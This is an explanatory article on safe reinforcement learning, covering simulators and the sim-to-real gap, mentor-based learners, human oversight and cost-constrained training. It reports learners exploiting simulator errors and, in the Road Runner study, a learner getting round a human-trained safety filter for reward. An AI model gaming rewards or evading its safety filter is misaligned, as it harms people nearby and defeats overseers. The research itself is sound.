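# Safe training environments for reinforcement learning and the gap between simulation and the real world

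## Learning by trial and error, and why it is moved into simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores over time. Engineers have used it to make robots walk and grasp, to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor and to tune language models. Nobody has to write down the right action for every situation, but the system learns that an action is bad by taking it, and some bad actions injure people or cause irreparable damage.

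Engineers therefore do most of the trial and error somewhere harmless, usually in a simulator, which is a program that imitates the real setting so that a system can practise without affecting it. The system must later work in the real setting, called its deployment environment, which no simulator matches exactly. As a result, a system can pass every test in simulation and still fail, sometimes dangerously, once deployed.

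### States, actions and rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. At any moment the office is in some state, which includes where the robot is, whether the mop is wet, and where the dirt lies. The robot picks an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. The office then changes to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment's dynamics determine how the state changes in response to actions. The robot chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network.

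The standard formal model of trial-and-error learning is the Markov decision process. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. R gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A real robot rarely sees the whole state (its camera cannot see behind a desk, for example), so it works from an observation, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process.

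The learner tries to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Suppose the robot gets −1 for every step that leaves the floor dirty and +20 for the step that finishes the job, with γ = 0.9. Finishing on the third step gives −1 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 14.3. Finishing on the fifth gives about 9.7. The robot has no instruction to hurry, but a policy that maximises return will hurry anyway.

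This approach relies on a large assumption, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis. It holds that a designer can express a goal as a reward signal and leave the learner to work out the behaviour. The reward in the example does not account for sockets, vases or people's feet, so a policy can maximise it without avoiding any of them.

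### Why the learner has to take risks

A robot that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one. It has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the robot takes the best action it knows on most steps and a random action on a small fraction ε of them.

Random mopping is mostly harmless. The robot scrubs too hard or misses a corner, and learns from the result. But random choice is as likely to pick a dangerous action, such as putting a wet mop into a power socket, as any other. Suppose the robot has ten actions to choose from when it stands beside a socket, one of which pushes the mop into it, and that ε is 0.1. Random choice alone then selects that action on an average of one step in a hundred. Over 500 such steps, the chance of this happening at least once is above 99 per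 cent.

If a robot starts out knowing nothing, a huge penalty for wetting a socket has no effect until the robot has put the mop in the socket and received the penalty. Even then, a neural network usually needs many examples of a mistake before it reliably avoids it.

Another reply is to write a rule, such as one that keeps the mop away from sockets. Amodei and colleagues granted that such rules are often enough in real projects, and gave the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that gains altitude whenever it flies too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. It works less well for something like a power grid. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that switches several circuit breakers in quick succession because it has no information about how long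 real breakers take to respond. This can cause a short circuit, and then a fire or a blackout. Each switching action looks harmless by itself, and a designer would have to think of the timing problem before writing a rule against it.

### Harm during learning and harm after deployment

The mop in the socket is an example of harm done during training. A robot can also do harm after training, even if its policy looked safe throughout. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that learned to use harsh cleaning agents on factory floors and then used them in an office, and another that tried to wash an office pet with soap because it had never encountered a pet before. Each robot applies a policy it has already learned, rather than experimenting, and does so with full confidence in a situation its training did not include.

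In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named these two problems "safe exploration" and "distributional shift" and included them in a list of five concrete research problems about accidents in machine learning. The other three (side effects, reward hacking and the cost of human supervision) arise when the designer's objective is wrong or too expensive to check, but safe exploration and distributional shift can cause an accident even when the objective is right. Neither idea was new, and the paper described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the five. The paper's lasting contribution was to pair the two and insist that both were ordinary engineering problems open to experiment.

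For safe exploration the paper listed six remedies:

- Change what the learner maximises so that rare disasters weigh more, for instance by optimising the worst case or penalising variance in the return.
- Begin from an expert's demonstrations, so that the robot has less to discover and can stay close to what the expert did.
- Explore in a simulator, learn there what is dangerous, and act more conservatively in the real world.
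- Let the robot experiment freely, but only where people can recover from even its worst action. A bare tiled room with no sockets would do.
- Use a trusted policy, together with a model of the environment, to rule out any action from which the trusted policy could not recover.
- Ask a person before doing anything risky. The learner may need to ask too often, or too fast for anyone to judge, so it has to be good at telling which actions are worth asking about.

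The remedies for distributional shift were more statistical. The paper considered a system that trains on data from one distribution, p₀, and then meets another, p\*. The goal was for the system to often do well on p\* and to detect when it is doing badly. If only the mix of situations changes, while the right answer in each situation stays the same, a designer can reweight the training examples by how much more common each is under p\*. But the weights become very unstable when the two distributions are far apart, and the designer cannot check from the data that the right answers have stayed the same, so the method can fail without warning. The alternatives were to assume less about the world, to estimate a system's error rate on new data without labels, or to train on many different distributions and hope that the next one resembles them. A system that detected it was doing badly could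 ask for help, gather more information or fall back on a cautious policy.

The paper is most useful as history. When it appeared, nobody had tried the risk-sensitive criteria with deep neural networks, and much of its list was only proposed. But it contains early forms of most methods that researchers now use. One large family of methods records harm as a separate number, called the cost, and limits its expected total.

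### What a simulator buys

Exploring in simulation became the default remedy from the 2016 list. Da and colleagues report that training now happens mainly in simulators, because real data is scarce and the consequences of a harmful action can be unbearable. When the simulated cleaning robot puts its mop in the socket, the program subtracts points and resets the room, so the robot can repeat the mistake thousands of times without doing any real damage.

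In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained robots to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robots received +10 for arriving, −10 for a collision, and a smaller reward for each bit of progress. A collision with a real robot might break a sensor or bruise someone's shin, while a simulated one only incurs the −10 penalty and starts a new attempt.

Speed is as important a reason as safety for training in simulators. Wang and colleagues tested five robot designs on a single high-end consumer graphics card. With their fastest learning algorithm, policies first reached 100 successful training episodes in a row after an average of 17 to 33 seconds, depending on the design. They then ran policies on physical robots, including wheeled, four-legged and humanoid ones, with no further training. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) explains that the speed comes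 from simulating many copies of the robot in parallel and keeping both the simulation and the learning on the graphics processor, which avoids slow data transfers to and from the main processor. *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small free-flying spacecraft, runs 4,096 copies at once, each about 134 times faster than real time, which works out to a little over six days of experience per second.

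Training on real hardware is much slower than training in simulation. Zhou and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm for 10 million steps on a simulated video game and on a physical set-up, in which the learner watched a screen through a camera and pressed keys through an emulated keyboard. The simulated run took 0.3 days and the physical run took 19.1 days. Learning on real machines is still possible. Zhou and colleagues describe a project by Google and Berkeley in which seven robot arms learned to pick up objects from 580,000 real grasps. But few groups can run seven robot arms long enough to collect that much data, and a failed grasp is among the least harmful mistakes a machine can make in the real world.

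Engineers who train robots in simulation give up some accuracy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states that there are no perfect simulators. Some of the speed comes from leaving things out. FlashNav represents each robot as a flat outline sliding over a map of occupied and empty squares, and the fast mode of SmallSatSim does not model contact between objects. A flat outline may be enough for steering around furniture, but it would be useless for mopping, which depends on how a wet cloth drags across a floor.

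A learner can also exploit a simulator's errors, which is worse than being hampered by them. It searches for whatever raises the return, and an error in the simulated physics can do that. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score well purely by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and corner cases, and that running such a policy on a real robot can endanger people nearby. Moving training into a simulator therefore removes nearly all the harm done during learning, but it adds a new source of harm after deployment.

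### Measuring the gap

The sim-to-real gap puts a number on the loss. Da and colleagues define it, for a policy π trained in simulation, as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where ψ is any measure of performance, ψₛ its value in the simulator and ψᵣ its value in the real world. The policy has to be the same one in both places, and so does the measure. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that act through software tools.

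Here are three policies for the cleaning robot, with invented scores for the percentage of rooms each leaves clean:

| Policy | Simulator | Real office | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96 | 71 | 25 |
| Careful | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the table uses the same simulator, so the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues call this difference in scores the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. They add that a policy can transfer well despite a large mismatch if it is robust to the differences. The table also shows that choosing a policy by its simulator score can be a mistake, since the fast policy scores highest in the simulator but the careful one scores highest in the office.

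A robot must perform well in the real world as well as have a small gap between its simulated and real performance. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising that gap, which, taken literally, is best met by a robot that never moves. They also take the absolute value of the difference, which hides whether the score was higher in simulation or in reality, and this matters for safety. If the measure is the number of wet sockets per month, where lower is better, the dangerous case is a negative gap, with few wet sockets in the simulator and more in the office.

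The measured gap can be very large. Zhou and colleagues tested policies on the game Breakout, scaling scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. The policy trained in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation but 0.02 on the physical set-up. The camera alone was enough to cause this failure, although its picture was only slightly blurred, dimmed and distorted, and a person could have played from it easily. A policy trained on the physical set-up from the start reached 0.49, so the task was still learnable. This result comes from one game and one standard algorithm. It is closer to a worst case than a typical one, since nothing was done to prepare the policy for a camera, and transfer went much better with the FlashNav robots.

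Zhou and colleagues then tested the policy that had learned on the physical set-up with the cropped camera image shifted by five pixels. Its score fell from 0.49 to 0.02. Training in the real world had closed the sim-to-real gap, but the policy was still vulnerable to small changes, and real settings keep changing. *Position* (2026) points out that robots wear out and their dynamics drift, and argues that deployed systems should therefore keep learning. That would bring exploration and its hazards back into the real world. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a learner unsure of the dynamics is exploring every time it acts, and that any of those actions may end in catastrophe.

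## Irreversible mistakes and human help during training

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. Its guarantees concern regret, the reward a learner misses compared with a reference policy, usually the best available. A typical theorem shows that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If a cleaning robot makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and loses one point for each, its average loss is a thousandth of a point per step, which counts as a success. That is reasonable if the mistakes are missed corners, but if the robot is wetting electrical sockets, the first mistake may burn the building down, and no later steps can make up for the loss.

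Theorists usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the learner can recover from anything. A common form of this assumption is ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1 (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*). Other guarantees assume that someone resets the learner after each attempt, which works in a simulator but not in an office. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up.

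That last standard is very weak, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. A learner that picks Hell still gets a perfect score from then on, because no action available there is better than any other. Under a stricter standard, no algorithm can guarantee a good result without prior knowledge or someone to ask, because the learner has only one guess.

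### Why a learner that must become optimal keeps taking risks

Cohen and colleagues worked out what happens to a very general learner once ergodicity is gone. The learner gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and never gets a reset. It may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that contain traps, change over time or depend on the whole past. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner with policy π is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment of this class,

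$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

where hₜ is everything that has happened before step t, V^π is the value of the learner's policy from there, and V\* is the best value anyone could get from there. This is the lenient standard again: a learner at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as possible in the pit.

The theorem needs one further assumption, called No Heaven: in the true environment, no course of action can bring the value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Occasional maximal rewards are allowed. A learner that had found such a heaven could stop looking for anything better. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the learner no longer keeps meeting some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would bring the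 event about with at least some fixed probability.

If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner either gets destroyed or ends up with no lasting opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself, so losing all of them implies a great loss of capacity.

The proof depends on a second environment that the learner can never rule out. Suppose the cleaning robot stands beside a socket again and again, but only ever puts the mop in n times. The second environment behaves just like the true one until the mop goes in for time n + 1, and then pays maximal reward forever. A computer could calculate its probabilities, so it belongs to the class. Because the robot never makes attempt n + 1, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments.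 In the second one, however, it passes up a value of 1 every time it stands beside the socket, while under No Heaven, the value it actually gets stays below 1. The shortfall never shrinks to zero, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal.

An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each try has at least an ε chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which falls to zero as N grows.

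Cohen and colleagues proved nearly the same result for a weaker standard, which requires only the average shortfall to vanish. This result requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a fraction of all steps that does not shrink to zero. They also found that three well-known algorithms that meet either standard try everything whether or not No Heaven holds.

The theorem sets no date by which a learner must be destroyed or incapacitated, so a learner could satisfy it and still run safely for centuries. The result also depends on the very large class of environments in which the learner must eventually become optimal. An engineer who knows that touching a wet socket never brings a large reward can build that knowledge in, and the robot then has no reason to keep checking. "Incapacitated" can also be too harsh a word. It covers a robot in a bare tiled room with nothing in reach that could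 destroy it, which may be exactly what the designers wanted, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program. The theorem rules out a learner that starts with no knowledge, explores by itself, is guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every environment in the class, and stays both intact and capable.

The obvious thing to give up is the guarantee of optimality. AIXI, a theoretical learner that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the learner starts out considering these two cases equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared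 with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The learner then does better to stop trying the action, so it will never discover the higher reward even if that reward begins at step 101.

### Asking instead of trying

Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the limit, it gets at least as much reward as the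 mentor would.

In tests, a simplified Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outscored both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. However, the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, those beliefs can be wrong, and the theorem does not rule out that they lead it into a trap.

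Safety itself becomes the objective in the work of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step t the learner sees a situation xₜ and either picks an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The learner tries to maximise the product

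$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

which is the probability of getting through all T steps.

Multiplying the chances of safety at each step penalizes small risks much more than averaging them does. If every step has a 0.999 chance of being safe, the average is 0.999 however long the robot runs, but the chance of no catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, over 1,000 steps and about 0.005 per cent over 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps, the robot must keep the risk per step to about one in a million. Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as T grows.

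The learner never sees the payoffs, since nobody in the real world observes the probability of an accident that did not happen. It has to generalise from what the mentor has shown it. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization":

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If the mentor showed the learner what to do in situation x′, doing the same in a similar situation x is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

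Even so, in the general case, the worst-case regret goes to 1 for any algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls to zero. This means there are cases where the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use help in one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

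For example, when L = 1, a learner might take a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections and ask for help 1,000 times. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks and has to guess. It guesses wrong in about half of these, taking roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 0.001 per cent.

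This worst-case result depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern that a learner could pick up. The positive result in the same 2024 paper assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes. One version requires situations that are not too concentrated in any one region and a class with finite VC dimension, meaning a limit on how many situations the class can match with every possible combination of actions. Another version allows an adversary to choose the situations, but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

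Under either version, a fairly simple algorithm works. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has chosen that policy's recommended action in a sufficiently similar situation, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous any one of them can be. Both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero as T grows.

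A learner that avoids catastrophe may still fail to clean the office. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to learners that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. It compares the learner and the mentor on separate runs from the same starting point, so a learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven accumulates regret at every later step. The proof splits the learner's regret into the part from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the part from choosing worse actions in the states it is in. The total is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, so if that regret goes to zero, the average regret per step does too. The learner then performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

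The bound on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions if one number describes the situation, 530,000 if ten do, and 930,000 if a hundred do. These are upper limits, and a real learner might need far fewer, but for anything as complicated as an office they would allow a question at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded examples, so that the learner does not have to cover the whole space with questions.

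### A person who blocks bad actions

Three years before the Cohen theorem, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human help in deep reinforcement learning on three Atari games. A person checked the learner's proposed action at every step, rather than waiting for the learner to ask for help. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. After four and a half hours, the researchers used the recorded decisions to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's choices. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and was meant to stay in place permanently. It was an early safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks the unsafe ones.

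Nobody minds if a video-game character dies, so the researchers had to choose what would count as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, against 1 per 200 with no oversight |

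Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When it was penalized a large number of points for each catastrophe but nobody blocked its actions, it still never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it kept forgetting the penalty. Even after the learner had mastered the game, continued training on other things made the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drift between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off further learning and had the policy always take its top-rated action, the attempts stopped altogether. So even a learner that has already discovered a penalty may have to repeat the mistake to remember it.

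The Blocker failed in Road Runner because the learner could score more points by getting past it. Dying at the right moment sends the player back through part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, which looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples, and waited there for the Coyote. The death rate climbed almost as high as it was without oversight.

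Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to one death in 10,000 frames. At that rate, the agent still has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames, which would be far too dangerous for a robot near people, though excellent for a game.

They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

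$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person takes over each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours of human time. But ρ was that low only because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the learner had mostly stopped, ρ rose to around 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take 110 days to collect. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time at a year or more.

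### Correcting real robots

Robotics researchers have since achieved much more with human help, partly by relying on it less. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that taught robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard and threading a belt over pulleys. Training began with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practised on the real hardware while a person watched. When the arm was stuck or heading for a state it could not get out of, the person took over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions.

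The learning algorithm stored those corrections alongside the original demonstrations and kept training on both. It could improve on them because its reward came from a separate classifier that detected whether the job was done. People intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. The share of time under human control fell to zero on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot it.

The final policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on nearly every task, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training (the belt task took six). Imitation learning averaged 49.7 per cent, with about as many attempts and corrections on most tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on fitting a car dashboard panel. Flipping an object in a pan still reached 100 per cent, so the value of corrections varies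 widely between tasks.

For tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL supplemented the person's oversight with a low-level controller that limited how hard the arm could push, so that even random actions would be tolerable. The motherboard booted after the robot had assembled it, which is decent evidence that the robot had learned without wrecking the parts, but not that it could learn safely around people.

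The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a far larger model in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Training starts from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot attempts a job, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The system uses those predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy on all the marked data. When the robot works on its own, the system instructs the policy to produce "better" actions.

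Training for cardboard box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. By the end, the number of boxes finished per hour had doubled. On the hardest jobs, espresso and mixed laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Corrections were again not always necessary. The policy for folding T-shirts and shorts passed 90 per cent success after a single round of 300 attempts with no human takeovers. In another test, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts, also without takeovers, raised its success to 97 per cent. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and get past obstacles to exploration, and the robot's own practice as a way to improve speed and finer points. Both robot projects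 mainly measured success and speed, and neither set out to estimate how often a learning robot would hurt someone.

The 2026 work mostly aims to learn more from each correction or to need fewer corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) changes how the learner rates actions close to those a person chose, and compares the result with HIL-SERL on five real-arm tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) aims to reduce the supervisor's workload. In earlier systems, a person generally watches the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correction. UniIntervene++ gives those jobs, and the decision to return control, to a second learned agent that trains alongside the policy. A person can still take over as a last resort.

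### When the mentor or the learner falls short

All of these methods make the learner's safety depend on whoever is helping it. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.9999 chance of acting safely at each step, the mentor has about a 37 per cent chance of acting safely throughout 10,000 steps, and a learner with the same chance still meets the guarantee. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps forgo an application if no such mentor exists.

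π\*0.6 makes a similar assumption in its training data, where every human correction automatically gets the "better" mark. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. But they also report that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts cannot keep up a consistent quality. A different method, which *UniIntervene++* describes, avoids the problem by treating the start of an intervention as a penalty for what the robot was doing. It learns that something was wrong without assuming that the person's next move was right.

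A mentor who demonstrates also needs less insight than one who blocks. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking wherever people can recognise danger as it arises, since it interferes least with a learner that is otherwise doing well, but they doubt that people can always recognise danger. A person may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it would not occur to them, and may still fail to see the danger when a machine begins it. A learner that copies the person avoids that sequence, while one under a blocking overseer might get most of the way through it.

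Speed is a harder limit on human oversight. The overseer in Pong needed 0.8 seconds per decision, and the researchers had to slow the games down. π\*0.6 sends its arms 50 commands a second, or about 40 in the time that one such decision takes. Nobody can approve those commands one at a time, so a supervisor has to anticipate trouble and take over for a stretch. This works when an accident can still be prevented at the last moment, as with the catastrophes Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose, but not when a learner trips several circuit breakers in quick succession. Speed was also a problem in HIL-SERL, on a task where the robot used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. The researchers found live correction impractical and gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead.

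Human attention is also scarce. Even when HIL-SERL's intervention rate reaches zero, someone must stand by with the controller, because only that person decides when help is needed. The labelling errors in Road Runner occurred in a short session that the researchers oversaw themselves, although they had every reason to concentrate. Spending 20 minutes on corrections cut deaths twentyfold.

The theoretical learners save human attention by asking for help only in unfamiliar situations, so they have to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need an exact measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Choosing the measure is also difficult. A 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray is very close to a 3-millimetre one on most scales, but if the risk of cancer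 jumps at 3 millimetres, a safe measure has to treat them as far apart.

Saunders and colleagues considered letting the overseer take breaks while the learner was in familiar situations. They concluded that whatever decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Their own Blocker missed one in a corner of the screen that any person would have noticed was different. A change that disrupts the policy but that a person would barely notice may be worse, because a supervisor who sees nothing unfamiliar has no reason to intervene. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), reviewing recent systems that combine human correction with reinforcement learning, notes that they do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes.

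## Limits on expected harm during learning

People are too slow and too few to check every action of a learning robot. Researchers therefore often build harm into the learning problem itself, as a second number alongside the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it touches a socket, a vase or a person, and 0 at every other step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost of this kind and a cost limit. The learner has to solve

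$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the cost limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. The theory usually discounts later costs just as it discounts later rewards, while most experiments simply add up the costs over an episode, which is one attempt from start to reset.

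*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. For a small task with known dynamics, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. That policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the robot can take a quick route through a crowded corridor, which earns 10 points at an expected cost of 40, or a slow route, which earns 4 points at an expected cost of 10. With a limit of 25, a robot that always takes the same route has to take the slow one. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose its route earns 7 points on average at an average cost of 25. It meets the limit, even though its expected cost is above 25 on the days it takes the quick route, which is about half of them.

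### Why cost stays separate from reward

It would be simpler to multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and use an ordinary learning algorithm, but nobody knows the right weight in advance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer has no way to convert a safety requirement into a weight and check it before training.

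Small changes in the weight can have large effects. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred massive costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. The same weight can also be too high for one task and too low for another. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 1 on several tasks with a cost limit of 25. A humanoid with a speed limit became far more cautious than necessary, ending training with an average cost of 1.0, while a robot that pushed a block past hazards ended with 150.8.

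A separate cost also carries over to other tasks more easily. For example, Ray and colleagues note that a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. They accept that a designer can get a cost function wrong, just like a reward function, and suggest that learners could infer costs from human feedback. A cost limit controls only the harms that someone has expressed as a cost.

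### Adjusting the price of harm

The most common way to train under a cost limit is the primal-dual method, which searches for the weight during training. It uses a quantity called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$$

The multiplier λ is never negative and works as a price on cost. The policy changes to increase L, while λ changes to decrease it. In practice, the algorithm repeats three steps:

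1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the average cost C.
2. It improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning update, but with reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward.
3. It updates the multiplier, where η is a small step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$$

Suppose λ starts at 0, the average cost is 40, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. The excess is 15, so λ rises by 0.15. In the next policy update, each unit of cost reduces the reward by 0.15. If the average cost then falls to 10, λ falls by 0.15 and returns to 0. The maximum in the formula stops λ from going below 0, because a negative λ would reward the robot for doing harm. If the average cost is exactly 25, λ stays the same.

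Under suitable mathematical conditions, this process converges to the best policy that meets the limit. This guarantee applies only to the final policy, because λ takes time to rise whenever the robot finds a new way to earn reward by causing harm. If λ needs to reach 5 and the cost stays at 40, λ takes 34 updates to rise from 0, and the robot runs a batch of overly harmful episodes before each update.

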